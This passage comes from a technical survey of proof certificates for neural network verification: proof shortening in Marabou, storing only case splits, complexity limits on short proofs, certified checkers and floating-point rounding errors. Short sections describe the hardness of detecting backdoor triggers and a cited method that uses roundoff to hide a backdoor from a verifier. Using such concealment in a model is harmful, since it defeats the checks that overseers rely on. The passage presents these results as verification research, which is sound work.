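The smallest set of lemmas for each vector need not give the smallest proof overall, because some lemmas depend on many others. The third algorithm, a global variant of the greedy one, tries to discard lemmas with the most dependencies first. The study compared all three on six benchmarks:

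| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | Vectors in original proof | After dependency analysis | After greedy removal | After global variant | Checking time, original and greedy (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 300 | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 | 53,145 | 66.4 / 7.8 |
| cersyve (control systems) | 65–198 | 163,592 | 60,765 | 51,284 | 51,493 | 13.8 / 2.6 |
| Cora (images) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 15,200 | 8,820 | 11,550 | 1,633 / 266 |
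| MaxLeaky (wine data) | 112 | 55,343 | 42,225 | 34,853 | 34,847 | 2.7 / 1.9 |
| Robotics (navigation) | 32 | 25,550 | 11,982 | 8,017 | 8,027 | 0.32 / 0.11 |
| SafeNLP (text) | 128 | 55,067 | 17,136 | 10,119 | 10,063 | 5.9 / 1.0 |

Greedy removal and the global variant both shortened the proofs by 37 to 82 percent, mostly through dependency analysis. Only lemmas can be removed, so at least 82 percent of the vectors in the original ACAS Xu proofs were unnecessary lemmas. According to the paper's conclusion, dependency analysis achieves a reduction of an order of magnitude, but the measured reduction is at most a factor of five. The global variant considers the whole tree, which brought almost no additional benefit, and on Cora it left a third more vectors than the greedy algorithm.

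Checking time fell by 88 percent on ACAS Xu and 29 percent on MaxLeaky, which did not match the fall in the number of vectors. Isac and colleagues suspect that the remaining lemmas tend to have fewer nonzero entries, which makes them quicker to check. Verification took modestly more work, at most 24 percent more with greedy removal and 20 percent more with the global variant. On MaxLeaky both ran slightly faster than the original, possibly because of the new data structures.

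The effect on memory mattered more. Each of the 180 ACAS Xu queries was limited to 16 GB of memory and five hours. The original method ran out of memory on 57 of them and proved 82 properties. Dependency analysis alone never ran out of memory and proved 107, though 29 queries reached the time limit. Greedy removal produced shorter proofs but completed only 104, and the global variant completed 96. On SafeNLP, with 2 GB of memory, greedy removal cut memory failures from 272 to 208 out of 1,080.

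These failures also affect the averages in the table, which include only queries that every method finished. The queries that ran out of memory probably had some of the longest proofs, so the average for all true ACAS Xu properties is likely to be higher. The selection of benchmarks has a similar effect, because Isac and colleagues chose only those benchmarks from the annual verification competition that the proof-producing version of Marabou could handle reasonably well.

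Nobody could check even the reduced proofs by hand. At one minute per vector and eight hours a day, the average ACAS Xu proof, which covers one property of one of the 45 networks, would take 110 days. A minute is far too short. A neuron's incoming sum can have 50 weights, so a vector that combines just ten of these sums requires about 500 multiplications. At ten seconds per multiplication, such a vector takes 83 minutes, and at that rate the whole proof takes about 37 years of 2,000 working hours.

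### Storing less and recomputing more

A certificate can be much shorter if it leaves out the Farkas vectors. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, describe a format called APTP that stores only the case split. The file declares the variables, gives the input range and the negated property, and lists the leaves as combinations of neuron signs. Their example has four hidden neurons and four leaves:

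```
N4 < 0
N4 ≥ 0  and  N2 < 0
N4 ≥ 0  and  N2 ≥ 0  and  N1 ≥ 0
N4 ≥ 0  and  N2 ≥ 0  and  N1 < 0
```

A reader can see in a few seconds that these lines cover every case. The file doesn't record why any case is impossible, so the checker has to prove each one impossible again. After confirming that the leaves form a valid tree, it writes the network and the negated property as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables are 0 or 1 and represent ReLU phases. For each leaf, the checker adds the listed signs as constraints and uses a solver to check whether any solution remains. It certifies the proof only if no leaf has a solution.

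The checker reduces the work by fixing the phase of any ReLU that cannot change sign, testing several leaves in parallel, and skipping all the cases below a node that has no solution.

Duong and colleagues added the format to three verifiers, Marabou, NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN, and tested it on 400 problems with networks of up to 3,920 neurons. For the two verifiers whose run times they plotted, the checker certified 93.7 and 99.4 percent of the proofs. NeuralSAT's proofs had 95 leaves on average and αβ-CROWN's had 230. NeuralSAT's leaves were harder to check, with an average MILP complexity of 601 against 414, because a verifier that splits less often leaves more work in each leaf.

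They also compared their checker with Marabou's on 54 problems that Marabou had verified. The mean and median columns in the paper's slides must be swapped, because they list a mean of 4 seconds and a median of 204 for Marabou's checker, and a median of 204 would put the mean above 100. With the columns corrected, the median was 4 seconds for Marabou's checker and 3 for the new one, the means were 204 and 9 seconds, and the slowest problems took 785 and 38 seconds. On hard problems, solving the leaves again was about twenty times faster than reading and checking the stored vectors.

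The format would even allow a proof with a single leaf and no signs. Its file would be only a few lines longer than the query, and the checker would have to do the entire verification. A Marabou certificate, at the other extreme, contains every multiplier. The length of a proof is therefore not very informative unless the work of checking it is also limited.

### Why short proofs cannot be guaranteed

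An ideal certificate would be short and quick to check, and every true property would have one. Here "short" and "quick" mean polynomial in the length of the query. The following argument shows what such certificates would imply:

1. The question whether a ReLU network violates a linear property is NP-complete, so the question whether the property holds is coNP-complete. Any coNP question, such as whether a 3SAT puzzle has no solution, can be translated in polynomial time into a question about whether some network has some property.
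2. Suppose that every true property has a certificate of polynomial length.
3. Suppose also that a checker runs in polynomial time, accepts these certificates and never accepts one for a false property.
4. The certificate is then a short witness that a computer can check quickly, which is exactly what NP requires. The question whether the property holds is therefore in NP.
5. Since every coNP question translates into this one, every coNP question is in NP. Exchanging "yes" and "no" shows that every NP question is also in coNP, so NP = coNP.

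Whether NP equals coNP is an open problem, but most complexity theorists expect that they differ. If they do, some true properties have no short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Isac and colleagues made this point when they introduced Marabou's proofs in 2022.

The argument depends only on a certificate's length and the time needed to check it, so it applies equally to Farkas vectors, APTP files and any future format. It holds however hard the certificates are to find. A method that could always find them in polynomial time would prove an even stronger statement, P = NP. The single-leaf APTP proof doesn't contradict this, because its checker must solve an NP-hard problem.

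### What the argument leaves open

The argument concerns how proofs grow over an infinite family of queries, and it doesn't set a minimum proof length for any particular query. A specific property of an ACAS Xu network might have a one-page proof. Polynomial length also wouldn't guarantee that a person could read the proof. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and a proof whose length grew with the cube of that number could have about two trillion symbols.

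Some families of networks do have polynomial-size proofs. If the number of inputs and layers is fixed, the number of activation patterns that can occur grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. For example, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) finds the exact maximum of networks with three inputs and one layer of 32 ReLUs by examining 8,436 candidate points, although 32 neurons have over four billion conceivable patterns. This helps less in deeper networks. For ACAS Xu, which has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, the same kind of counting gives a limit of about 10^38 patterns, which is far below the 2^300 conceivable ones but still too many to check in practice.

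The order of splits also affects the proof's length. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives a small network in which splitting on one neuron first rules out a whole branch, while splitting on another first rules out neither branch and requires more splits.

For some queries, the proof grows exponentially whatever the order of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* warns of this growth but does not prove that it must occur. Property B yields a case where it does. Take n separate copies of the running example, each with its own input, and require the sum of h1 − h2 − x over all copies to be at most 1/10. The true sum is always 0. If a leaf leaves both ReLUs of some copy unsplit, the triangle relaxation still lets that copy contribute 1/2, as it did for property B, while the other copies contribute 0. The linear system at that leaf then has a solution,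 so it has no Farkas vector.

Every path to a leaf therefore needs at least one split for each copy, so a binary tree for n copies has at least 2^n leaves. For 40 copies, or 80 ReLUs, that is about a trillion leaves. Redrawing the triangles saves at most one split on each path. While two copies remain unsplit, either could cause the apparent violation, so neither copy's bounds can be tightened.

The property has a short proof under slightly different rules. Two leaves are enough to show that one copy contributes at most 0. Gokavarapu's merging rule allows a proof to record that bound at the root, handle the copies one at a time, and add up the results, so forty copies need 80 leaves. The trillion leaves come from the original rules, which make the tree repeat the same small argument in every branch. The NP versus coNP argument, by contrast, applies whatever the rules are.

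### Adding noise to the weights

The hard networks in these arguments have carefully chosen weights, which raises the question of whether a small random change to the weights would usually make verification easy. Researchers study such questions with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses the worst instance, random noise changes its numbers slightly, and the running time is averaged over the noise. It helped explain why Simplex is fast in practice despite its slow worst case.

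Soltanalian shows that adding noise to a network's weights and biases does not make exact verification efficient in general. Each weight and bias receives its own Gaussian noise, and the result is clipped to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded to a binary fraction, so the verifier still receives exact numbers. No sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of questions that randomized algorithms can answer in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Few complexity theorists expect that containment to hold. This hardness result applies even to networks with one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2^(−11), about 0.0005.

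The proof starts from a 3SAT puzzle with m clauses and builds a network with four ReLUs per clause. The network's largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some assignment makes every clause true from puzzles in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The largest output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 3m/10 for the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, about 0.017·m, on each side. Noise at the stated level shifts the output by at most about 0.009·m on average and changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore solve the NP-hard problem.

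This works only if the margin grows with the puzzle. In a numerical test, Soltanalian joined up to 128 small networks. The noise level at which the proof's guarantee failed half the time stayed near 0.0011 when every small network contained a false clause, but fell to 0.0000085 when only one did. Noise can therefore break hard instances that depend on a single narrow margin, but not those whose margin is spread across the whole network.

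This theorem limits running time, so a short proof could still exist even if finding it is slow. However, the same construction yields a conclusion about proof length that Soltanalian does not draw. Suppose safe networks usually had short, quickly checkable certificates after random noise was added. To show that a puzzle has no solution, a checker could build the corresponding network, add the noise and then check a certificate for the noisy network. Every coNP question would then have a short proof of this randomized kind, and by a known theorem the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Adding noise is therefore unlikely to guarantee short proofs either.

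Neither conclusion describes typical trained networks. Soltanalian says that faster verification remains possible for networks with few inputs, few ReLUs that can change phase, or wide margins produced by training.

### Backdoors, where neither answer has a guaranteed short proof

In ordinary verification, a violated property at least has a short counterexample, but in backdoor detection neither answer is guaranteed a short proof. Wurm proves that detecting a trigger whose pixels come from a finite list is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so if either "there is a backdoor" or "there is no backdoor" always had a short, quickly checkable certificate, NP would again equal coNP.

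The proof of hardness turns a logical game into a network. One player sets some true-or-false variables, and the other then sets the rest and tries to satisfy every clause of a formula. The patch contains the first player's variables, and the rest of the image contains the second player's. One output counts the satisfied clauses, and the output for the target class is fixed at the total number of clauses minus one half. A patch therefore forces the target class on every image exactly when the first player's choices leave the second player unable to satisfy all the clauses.

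For a very small patch, an auditor could check a certificate that no backdoor exists. A patch of nine black or white pixels has 512 versions, so the certificate could be a list of 512 images, each showing that a different version fails. With 256 shades of grey, the number of versions rises to about 5 × 10^21. In general, a manageable number of ordinary robustness checks cannot replace this list. Wurm shows that if polynomially many such checks were always enough to detect a backdoor, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

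Wurm's proof depends on the finite list of pixel values. If pixels could take any real value, the first player could set a variable to 1/2, which the network would treat as neither true nor false. This would amount to skipping a move in the game, and the network would no longer represent the original formula.

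## What a human can audit: the statement, the checker and the argument

A person who cannot read 50,000 Farkas vectors may still have good reason to believe what they prove. That depends on whether the formula expresses what the engineer meant (the statement), whether the program that accepted the certificate works correctly (the checker), and why the property holds (the argument). An auditor can confirm any one of these and still miss a serious problem in another.

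### A short proof of the wrong property

Adding three inequalities proves property A of the running example, that the output |x| is at most 1 for inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose the network's sensor delivers values between −10 and 10, and the person who wrote the query assumed that another program had already scaled them. The proof is still correct, a reader can follow every line, and any working checker will accept it. But the output can reach 10 in operation, because the proof covers only inputs between −1 and 1.

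An even shorter proof can be worse. If someone swaps the ends of the range and writes 1 ≤ x and x ≤ −1, no input satisfies the query, so every property holds. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2, and the same Farkas vector proves that y ≤ 1, that y ≤ −5 and that y > 100. An auditor can easily detect this mistake by removing the condition on the output and looking for an input that satisfies the remaining constraints. Finding one shows that the range is not empty. No such test exists for the scaling mistake, because the formula contains nothing about the sensor.

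Similar errors occur inside machine learning software. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias added along the wrong axis of a table of numbers, and an attention mask that wrongly lets a language model use words from later in the text. In each case the network still runs and may export without an error. A certificate for it can be valid and still concern a different computation from the one the network's designers intended.

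### A huge proof and a tiny checker

A proof tree that uses only splits and triangles has about a trillion leaves for forty copies of the running example, but its checker can be short enough for a programmer to read in an afternoon. If the checker is correct and accepts the tree, the property holds, so the auditor does not need to inspect the leaves.

The auditor still doesn't know why the property holds. It holds because h1 − h2 equals x in every copy, a fact that appears in none of the trillion leaves. The same reasoning also covers a hundred copies, a wider input range and a margin smaller than 1/10. The certificate covers only one network and one property, so the verifier has to produce a new one whenever somebody retrains the network.

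### The dispute over surveyable proofs

Philosophers and mathematicians argued about unreadable proofs long before anyone verified a neural network. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof reduces the theorem to well over a thousand configurations, and a computer checked each one, which nobody could repeat by hand.

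Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), argued that accepting Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof changes what the word "proof" means. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and confirm each step. A reader of Appel and Haken instead has to accept the report of an experiment in which a computer ran a program and printed a result. Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician whose colleagues come to accept theorems because "Simon says" so. His argument is hard to dismiss because it does not depend on the theorem being doubtful. He granted that computers are reliable, but pointed out that the evidence for this comes from experience, whereas mathematicians had thought of their knowledge as independent of experience.

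Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability matters for checking a proof but is not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, a proof too long to read is still a proof, and the computer gives people a new way to recognise it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker questioned the contrast with traditional mathematics in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980). They pointed out that anyone who uses a long hand calculation also relies on beliefs from experience, such as the belief that the person calculating was competent and careful. If relying on such beliefs makes a theorem empirical, many theorems were empirical before computers existed.

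*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argues that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work. Errors tend to surface along the way. Proofs that programs are correct are long and dull, so they attract no such readers. The paper's objection to these proofs also fits Farkas certificates well, since nobody has a reason to read a particular vector.

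Supporters of small checkers answer that a program used by thousands of people for unrelated theorems receives scrutiny that no single long proof would. The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the proof-checking system Automath in the 1960s, gave his name to the requirement that a small independent program be able to check every proof a system produces. Georges Gonthier's *Formal Proof—The Four-Color Theorem* (2008) describes how the proof assistant Coq checked the whole four-colour proof, including the parts that earlier authors had argued by hand. This largely answers the objection of De Millo and his colleagues, but not Tymoczko's, because the belief that Coq ran correctly still comes from experience.

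Tymoczko's point matters little to an engineer approving an aircraft controller, since everything else about the aircraft also rests on experience. Randy Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) draws a distinction that matters more. A machine can settle whether a file is a valid derivation in a given formal system, but only a person can judge whether the formal theorem means what readers take it to mean. For the four-colour theorem, that person reads a page or two of definitions, but a theorem about a neural network contains all the network's weights, which nobody can survey. The auditor has to confirm indirectly that the weights in the query match those on the aircraft, for example by comparing checksums, and that the program translating them into a formula works. Trusting a small checker therefore settles less for neural networks than it did for the four-colour theorem.

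### How verifiers arrive at wrong answers

Rounding can make a verifier report a false bound. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so 1 + 2^(−24) rounds to 1. A program that starts with 1 and adds 2^(−24) a thousand times ends with exactly 1, although the true sum is about 1.00006. If that sum is the largest possible value of an output y, the program will wrongly report that y ≤ 1. Using 64 bits makes the error much smaller but does not remove it. The usual remedy is to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down.

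Errors of this size mostly matter when a property barely holds, but a network can be designed to enlarge them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2^30 + s) − 2^30 gives 0 for every s from 0 to 64, because numbers just above 2^30 are 128 apart. Computing (2^30 − 2^30) + s instead gives s. A network built around such a sum can contain a signal that one program computes and another loses. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues similarly used roundoff to hide a backdoor from a verifier that was complete in theory.

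Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran old versions of ESBMC, a C program verifier they help to develop, on a benchmark of programs implementing neural networks. The number of wrong answers jumped in the 2022 and 2023 versions, reaching 295. The cause was a faulty implementation of k-induction, a general technique for reasoning about loops. No one had noticed the bug until the group published an earlier version of the benchmark. The 2024 version of ESBMC gave no wrong answers.

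The main competition in the field catches false reports of a violation more reliably than false claims that a property holds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. A tool that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample, and the organisers ran the network on it. The rules list no corresponding certificate for the answer that a property holds. When tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation had to prove its answer, so a false "holds" was detected only if a competitor found a counterexample.

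With these scores, an unsupported "holds" gains points on average if the chance of being caught is below 1 in 16, and that chance is lowest on the queries that competitors find hardest. Nothing suggests that the teams guess, but the score can't rule it out. αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which finished first and second, could provide more evidence, since they are two of the three verifiers that Duong and colleagues equipped with their proof format.

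### A checker with its own correctness proof

Marabou's C++ checker removes the need to trust the verifier, but it rounds its own sums, and nobody has proved that its code is correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, presented by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues at the ITP conference in 2025, describes a replacement that avoids both problems. Imandra is a programming language, a subset of OCaml, with a theorem prover. The correctness theorem applies to the same code that runs, rather than to a separate model of it. Imandra also computes with numbers of unlimited precision, so the checker doesn't need to round.

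They proved that if the checker accepts a proof tree for a query, the query has no solution. The proof is by induction on the tree:

1. At a leaf, the easier half of the Farkas lemma shows that a valid vector rules out every solution. This part takes nearly 200 lines of Imandra code, including auxiliary lemmas.
2. At a split, any solution of the parent query also satisfies at least one of the two child queries, so no solution can slip between the cases.
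3. If neither child has a solution, the parent has none either. Repeating the step upwards reaches the root, which is the original query.

In 2024, Desmartin and colleagues had certified only the core of the checker, so the theorem about whole trees is the main advance.

An error in the printed paper shows why machine checking helps. The printed lemma about ReLU splits sets the upper bound of the incoming sum to zero in both the active and inactive cases. In the active case, this wrongly excludes every positive incoming sum. A checker written from the printed lemma could accept a proof that the running example never outputs more than 1/10, although the example outputs 1 at x = 1. The Imandra code correctly leaves the upper bound unchanged in the active case, and the proof printed below the lemma also uses the correct bounds. The theorem is about the code, so the error in the printed lemma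 does not affect it.

The theorem does not cover lemmas, which Marabou's certificates normally contain and which are important for larger networks. The Imandra checker has code for lemmas, but Desmartin and colleagues have not yet proved that code sound, and they switched off the corresponding optimisations in Marabou for their experiments. The theorem also does not cover the translation of a network file and a requirement into the query, which is a matrix with bounds and a list of ReLUs. The group plans to extend the guarantee to Vehicle, a language for writing specifications of neural networks. Accepting the theorem also requires trusting Imandra itself.

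Exact arithmetic and provable code make the checker much slower. The average times in seconds were:

| Benchmark | ReLUs | Proofs checked | Marabou, solving | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

The paper gives the slowdown as a factor of 4.56 to 4.76, which is roughly Imandra's checking time divided by Marabou's solving time. Solving and checking together therefore took between five and six times as long as solving alone. Imandra was about 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on collision avoidance and 900 times slower on robot navigation.

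An earlier prototype had a smaller gap. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, compiled the Imandra code to ordinary OCaml and found it about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu proofs. Every example finished in under 40 minutes. They also tried storing vectors in search trees that skip the zeros. The trees were faster than plain lists, but the verification work used lists because they are easier to prove theorems about. The 2025 paper attributes the slowdown to both the lists and the exact arithmetic, but doesn't measure their effects separately.

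Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs in the 2025 experiment, so it found no case where rounding made the C++ program give the wrong result. The experiment excluded certificates of 5 MB or more, and rounding errors have more chances to affect the result in longer certificates.

### What TorchLean proves and what it assumes

TorchLean, a library for Lean, covers more of the steps from a network to a theorem about it. Lean is a programming language and theorem prover that checks proofs with a small trusted kernel. A user defines a network in a style resembling the machine learning library PyTorch, and TorchLean turns the definition into a graph of basic operations. It uses the same graph to run the network, compute bounds and state theorems. An external verifier can supply a certificate, but it does not have to be trusted, because a Lean program recomputes the parts needed to conclude that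 the property holds for the graph.

George and colleagues are unusually explicit about what still does:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the graph over the real numbers | defined in Lean |
| Translation of simple feedforward programs into graphs | proved |
| Translation of arbitrary TorchLean programs | not yet proved |
| Bounds for a selected set of operations | proved |
| Model of 32-bit arithmetic, bit by bit | defined in Lean and related to rounded real arithmetic by proof |
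| Agreement of actual processors with that model | assumed |
| Programs that run on graphics cards | assumed or tested |
| Arb and FLINT, libraries that bound functions such as e^x | assumed when used |

One TorchLean test used 30 robustness queries about handwritten digits in the competition's format. Lean's own methods proved up to six of them, and an external optimiser produced bounds for 13. The additional results count as TorchLean results only once Lean has replayed the bounds. The Lean runs used the language's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot reason about, so those six results depend on an assumption that the table lists as unproved. They also depend on a Python script that converts the network and property files.

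The bit-by-bit model avoids that assumption but is much slower. One step in a search for counterexamples to a controller's stability took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with the model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

### When the proof is exact and the network rounds

Even a perfect checker with exact arithmetic would prove properties only of the network's exact function. The deployed program rounds after almost every operation, so those properties can fail when it runs.

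Manino and colleagues give an example with a single activation function, SoftSign, defined as x / (|x| + 1). Over the real numbers it never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it can. The 32-bit numbers between 8 and 16 are 2^(−20) apart, and those between 16 and 32 are twice as far apart. If x increases from 15 by three steps of 2^(−20), adding 1 gives 16 plus three steps. This is halfway between two available numbers, and the rule for ties rounds it to 16 plus four steps. The denominator has then grown proportionally more (4 steps from 16) than the numerator (3 steps from 15), so the result falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

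The rounded network has the property too if its total rounding error is smaller than the margin by which the property holds over the real numbers. A neuron that adds 50 products in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic makes an error of at most about 50 × 2^(−24), or three millionths, of the sum of the products' absolute values. Later layers multiply that error by their weights and add new errors. TorchLean includes rules for adding up such errors through a computation graph.

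Property A has no margin because the output reaches exactly 1. It still holds under rounding because ReLU and sign changes introduce no error, and neither does the sum h1 + h2, since one of the two numbers is always zero. This argument is easy to check, but it differs from the one in the certificate.

It is also not always clear which rounded network the proof should cover. The result of rounded addition depends on the order of the terms, and ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not fix that order, so two machines can compute different outputs from the same file. Manino and colleagues ran into this problem when they translated competition networks into C. Competition tools had reported 208 properties as violated. For 2 of them, none of the tools' counterexamples violated the property in the C version.

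The competition's verifiers are supposed to reason about the exact network, but the organisers test counterexamples by running the rounded one. A counterexample caused only by rounding could therefore pass, even though the property holds for the exact network.

### Verifying the program that runs

The direct response is to verify the C code itself. A function of one 32-bit input has only about 4.3 billion cases, so a program can try them all, and the auditor needs to read only a short loop. Manino and colleagues used such exhaustive tests to establish the correct answers for activation functions. A network with five inputs, such as ACAS Xu, would have about 10^48 cases, which is too many to try.

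Beyond that size, a verifier has to reason about the code, and many of the methods used for ReLU networks stop working. For example, a Farkas vector proves a contradiction by regrouping sums, which can change a rounded result. The benchmark by Manino and colleagues contains 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They gave eight general software verifiers 15 minutes for each program. On average, a verifier answered 11 percent correctly and 3 percent wrongly, and returned no answer for the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but it also gave 121 wrong ones, all reports of violations that do not exist. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten faulty programs safe. Among the verifiers that gave no wrong answers, ESBMC had the most correct ones, with 162.

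The verifiers did best on single layers, where their average success rate was 42 percent. On two sets of networks taken from the competition, the rates were 3 percent and zero. Specialised verifiers handle far larger networks, but their proofs are about an idealised network. An engineer currently has to choose between such a proof and an attempt that very often produces none.

Limiting a neural network to fixed-width numbers does not make verification easy. Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that bit-exact verification can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, contains both NP and coNP, and most researchers believe it is larger than either. Marco Sälzer, François Schwarzentruber and Nicolas Troquard (2025) proved that verifying graph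 neural networks with fixed-width numbers is PSPACE-complete. Unless NP equals PSPACE, neither a "holds" nor a "violated" answer to such problems is guaranteed to have a short certificate.

For an ordinary feedforward network with 32-bit numbers, a counterexample is still short and easy to check, so deciding whether a violation exists is in NP. The 2021 result depends on letting the query specify a very large bit width in a few digits. A width of one million bits takes seven digits to write down, but a single value of that width takes a million bits.

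Another response is to build networks whose arithmetic never rounds. In a binarized network, every weight and every neuron's output is either −1 or 1, so each sum is a small whole number. Suppose a neuron has weights 1, −1 and 1 and outputs 1 when its sum is positive. That happens exactly when at least two of these three statements are true: the first input is 1, the second is −1, the third is 1. Every neuron can be written as a condition of the form "at least k of these n statements are true", and the verification query becomes a problem in true-or-false variables. Solvers for such problems have long been able to write proofs that independent programs can check.

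In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), Jiong Yang, Yong Kiam Tan and colleagues built a solver and a proof checker that handle these conditions directly. Older solvers need every condition broken down into clauses. Without extra variables, "at least 51 of these 100 statements are true" becomes about 10^29 clauses. Extra variables shorten the formula, but it then no longer resembles the network. Keeping the condition whole makes the statement easier to audit and the proof easier to find.

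Binarized networks usually include a normalisation step with real-valued constants, which somebody still has to convert correctly into the whole number k. The method also works only for networks trained in binarized form, so it cannot be used to prove properties of an existing floating-point controller.

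## Polynomial constraints and the growth of exact proofs

Farkas vectors are no longer enough once a query multiplies variables together. Exact decision procedures still exist for polynomial real arithmetic, but they need other kinds of certificates, and both the formulas and the proofs can grow much faster.

### When a query stops being linear

The simplest source of products is an activation such as z². Attention, which lets a language model relate words to one another, also multiplies numbers computed from one word by numbers computed from another, adds the products, and scales a third set of numbers by the sum. Even without softmax, which introduces exponentials, one attention layer has degree 3 in its inputs, and twelve such layers in sequence have degree 3^12 = 531,441.

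A nonlinear property adds much less to proof size than products inside the network do. Euclidean robustness of a ReLU network adds one quadratic constraint to the query. Once the ReLU phases are fixed, the query reduces to finding the distance from a given point to a polyhedron, which known algorithms can do in polynomial time. Wurm proves that a related privacy question is coNP-complete, like ordinary verification. It asks whether all inputs that lead to a given range of outputs lie close together in Euclidean distance. The greatest distance, if there is one, occurs at a corner of a polyhedron, so a corner can serve as a short witness that two such inputs are far apart. The quadratic term adds little because it is not multiplied again, whereas products inside a network pass from layer to layer and build up.

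### Uncertain weights

When the weights are unknowns, the network's constraints contain products of unknowns. Wurm asks whether small faults in the stored weights can lead to an unsafe output. This problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ), the class of problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a quantifier-free polynomial formula has a real solution. ∃ℝ includes all of NP, because the equation b·(1 − b) = 0 forces b to be 0 or 1, and it lies inside PSPACE.

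The proof starts from puzzles whose unknowns lie between 1/2 and 2 and whose constraints all have the form a + b = c or a·b = 1. The network has a single input, fixed at 1, and every neuron computes the identity. For the puzzle "x·y = 1 and y + y = x", the construction gives:

```
v1 = p1 · 1          the weight p1 stands for x
v2 = p2 · 1          the weight p2 stands for y
o  = q · 1
m  = q · v1          the same stored weight q, read a second time

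unsafe if   o = v2   and   m = 1   and   v2 + v2 = v1
```

The condition o = v2 makes q equal to y, so m = 1 means x·y = 1. The only solution is x = √2 and y = √2/2. A fault therefore leads to the unsafe outputs only if one weight is exactly √2. For a ReLU network, a counterexample is a list of fractions, but √2 is irrational, so the certificate has to describe it another way, for example as the root of t² − 2 between 1 and 2. The checker then has to calculate with that description.

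The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even when the allowed error in each weight shrinks like any fixed power of the number of weights. Wurm concludes that no polynomial-size mixed-integer linear program can express the problem unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

The construction needs the weight q to appear on two connections. Convolutional networks share weights in this way, because they apply the same weights at many positions in an image. Wurm leaves open what happens when every connection has its own weight with its own independent range, but that case has a simple answer. Suppose a weight θ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and multiplies a neuron's value u. If u is not negative, the product w can be any number with

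```
0.9 · u  ≤  w  ≤  1.1 · u
```

and if u is negative, the two bounds change places. Since θ appears nowhere else, the verifier can drop it and keep only w. Any w within the bounds comes from an allowed weight, namely w/u, or any weight at all if u = 0. The constraints are then linear, so for ReLU networks the question is in NP, and Farkas vectors work again. Hidden ReLU neurons never have negative outputs, so only connections from the inputs can need an extra case. An engineer can therefore check a small fully connected controller against independent memory faults without leaving linear arithmetic. In a convolutional network, one fault changes many connections at once, and the products remain.

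Polynomial activations cause the same difficulty even when the weights are fixed. Wurm notes that reachability, the question of whether some allowed input produces an output in a given region, is ∃ℝ-hard for every nonlinear polynomial activation.

### From five neurons to a billion terms

The formula for a polynomial network starts out small. This network has ten inputs and five layers, each with one squaring neuron:

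```
h1 = (b + a1·x1 + a2·x2 + … + a10·x10)²
h2 = h1²        h3 = h2²        h4 = h3²        y = h4²
```

Each layer doubles the degree, so L layers give degree 2^L, and y, after five layers, has degree 32 in the inputs. Eliminating h1 to h4 and multiplying everything out gives one polynomial. If b and the ten weights are all nonzero, that polynomial contains all 1,471,442,973 possible terms of degree at most 32 in ten variables. Reading them at one term per second would take more than 46 years.

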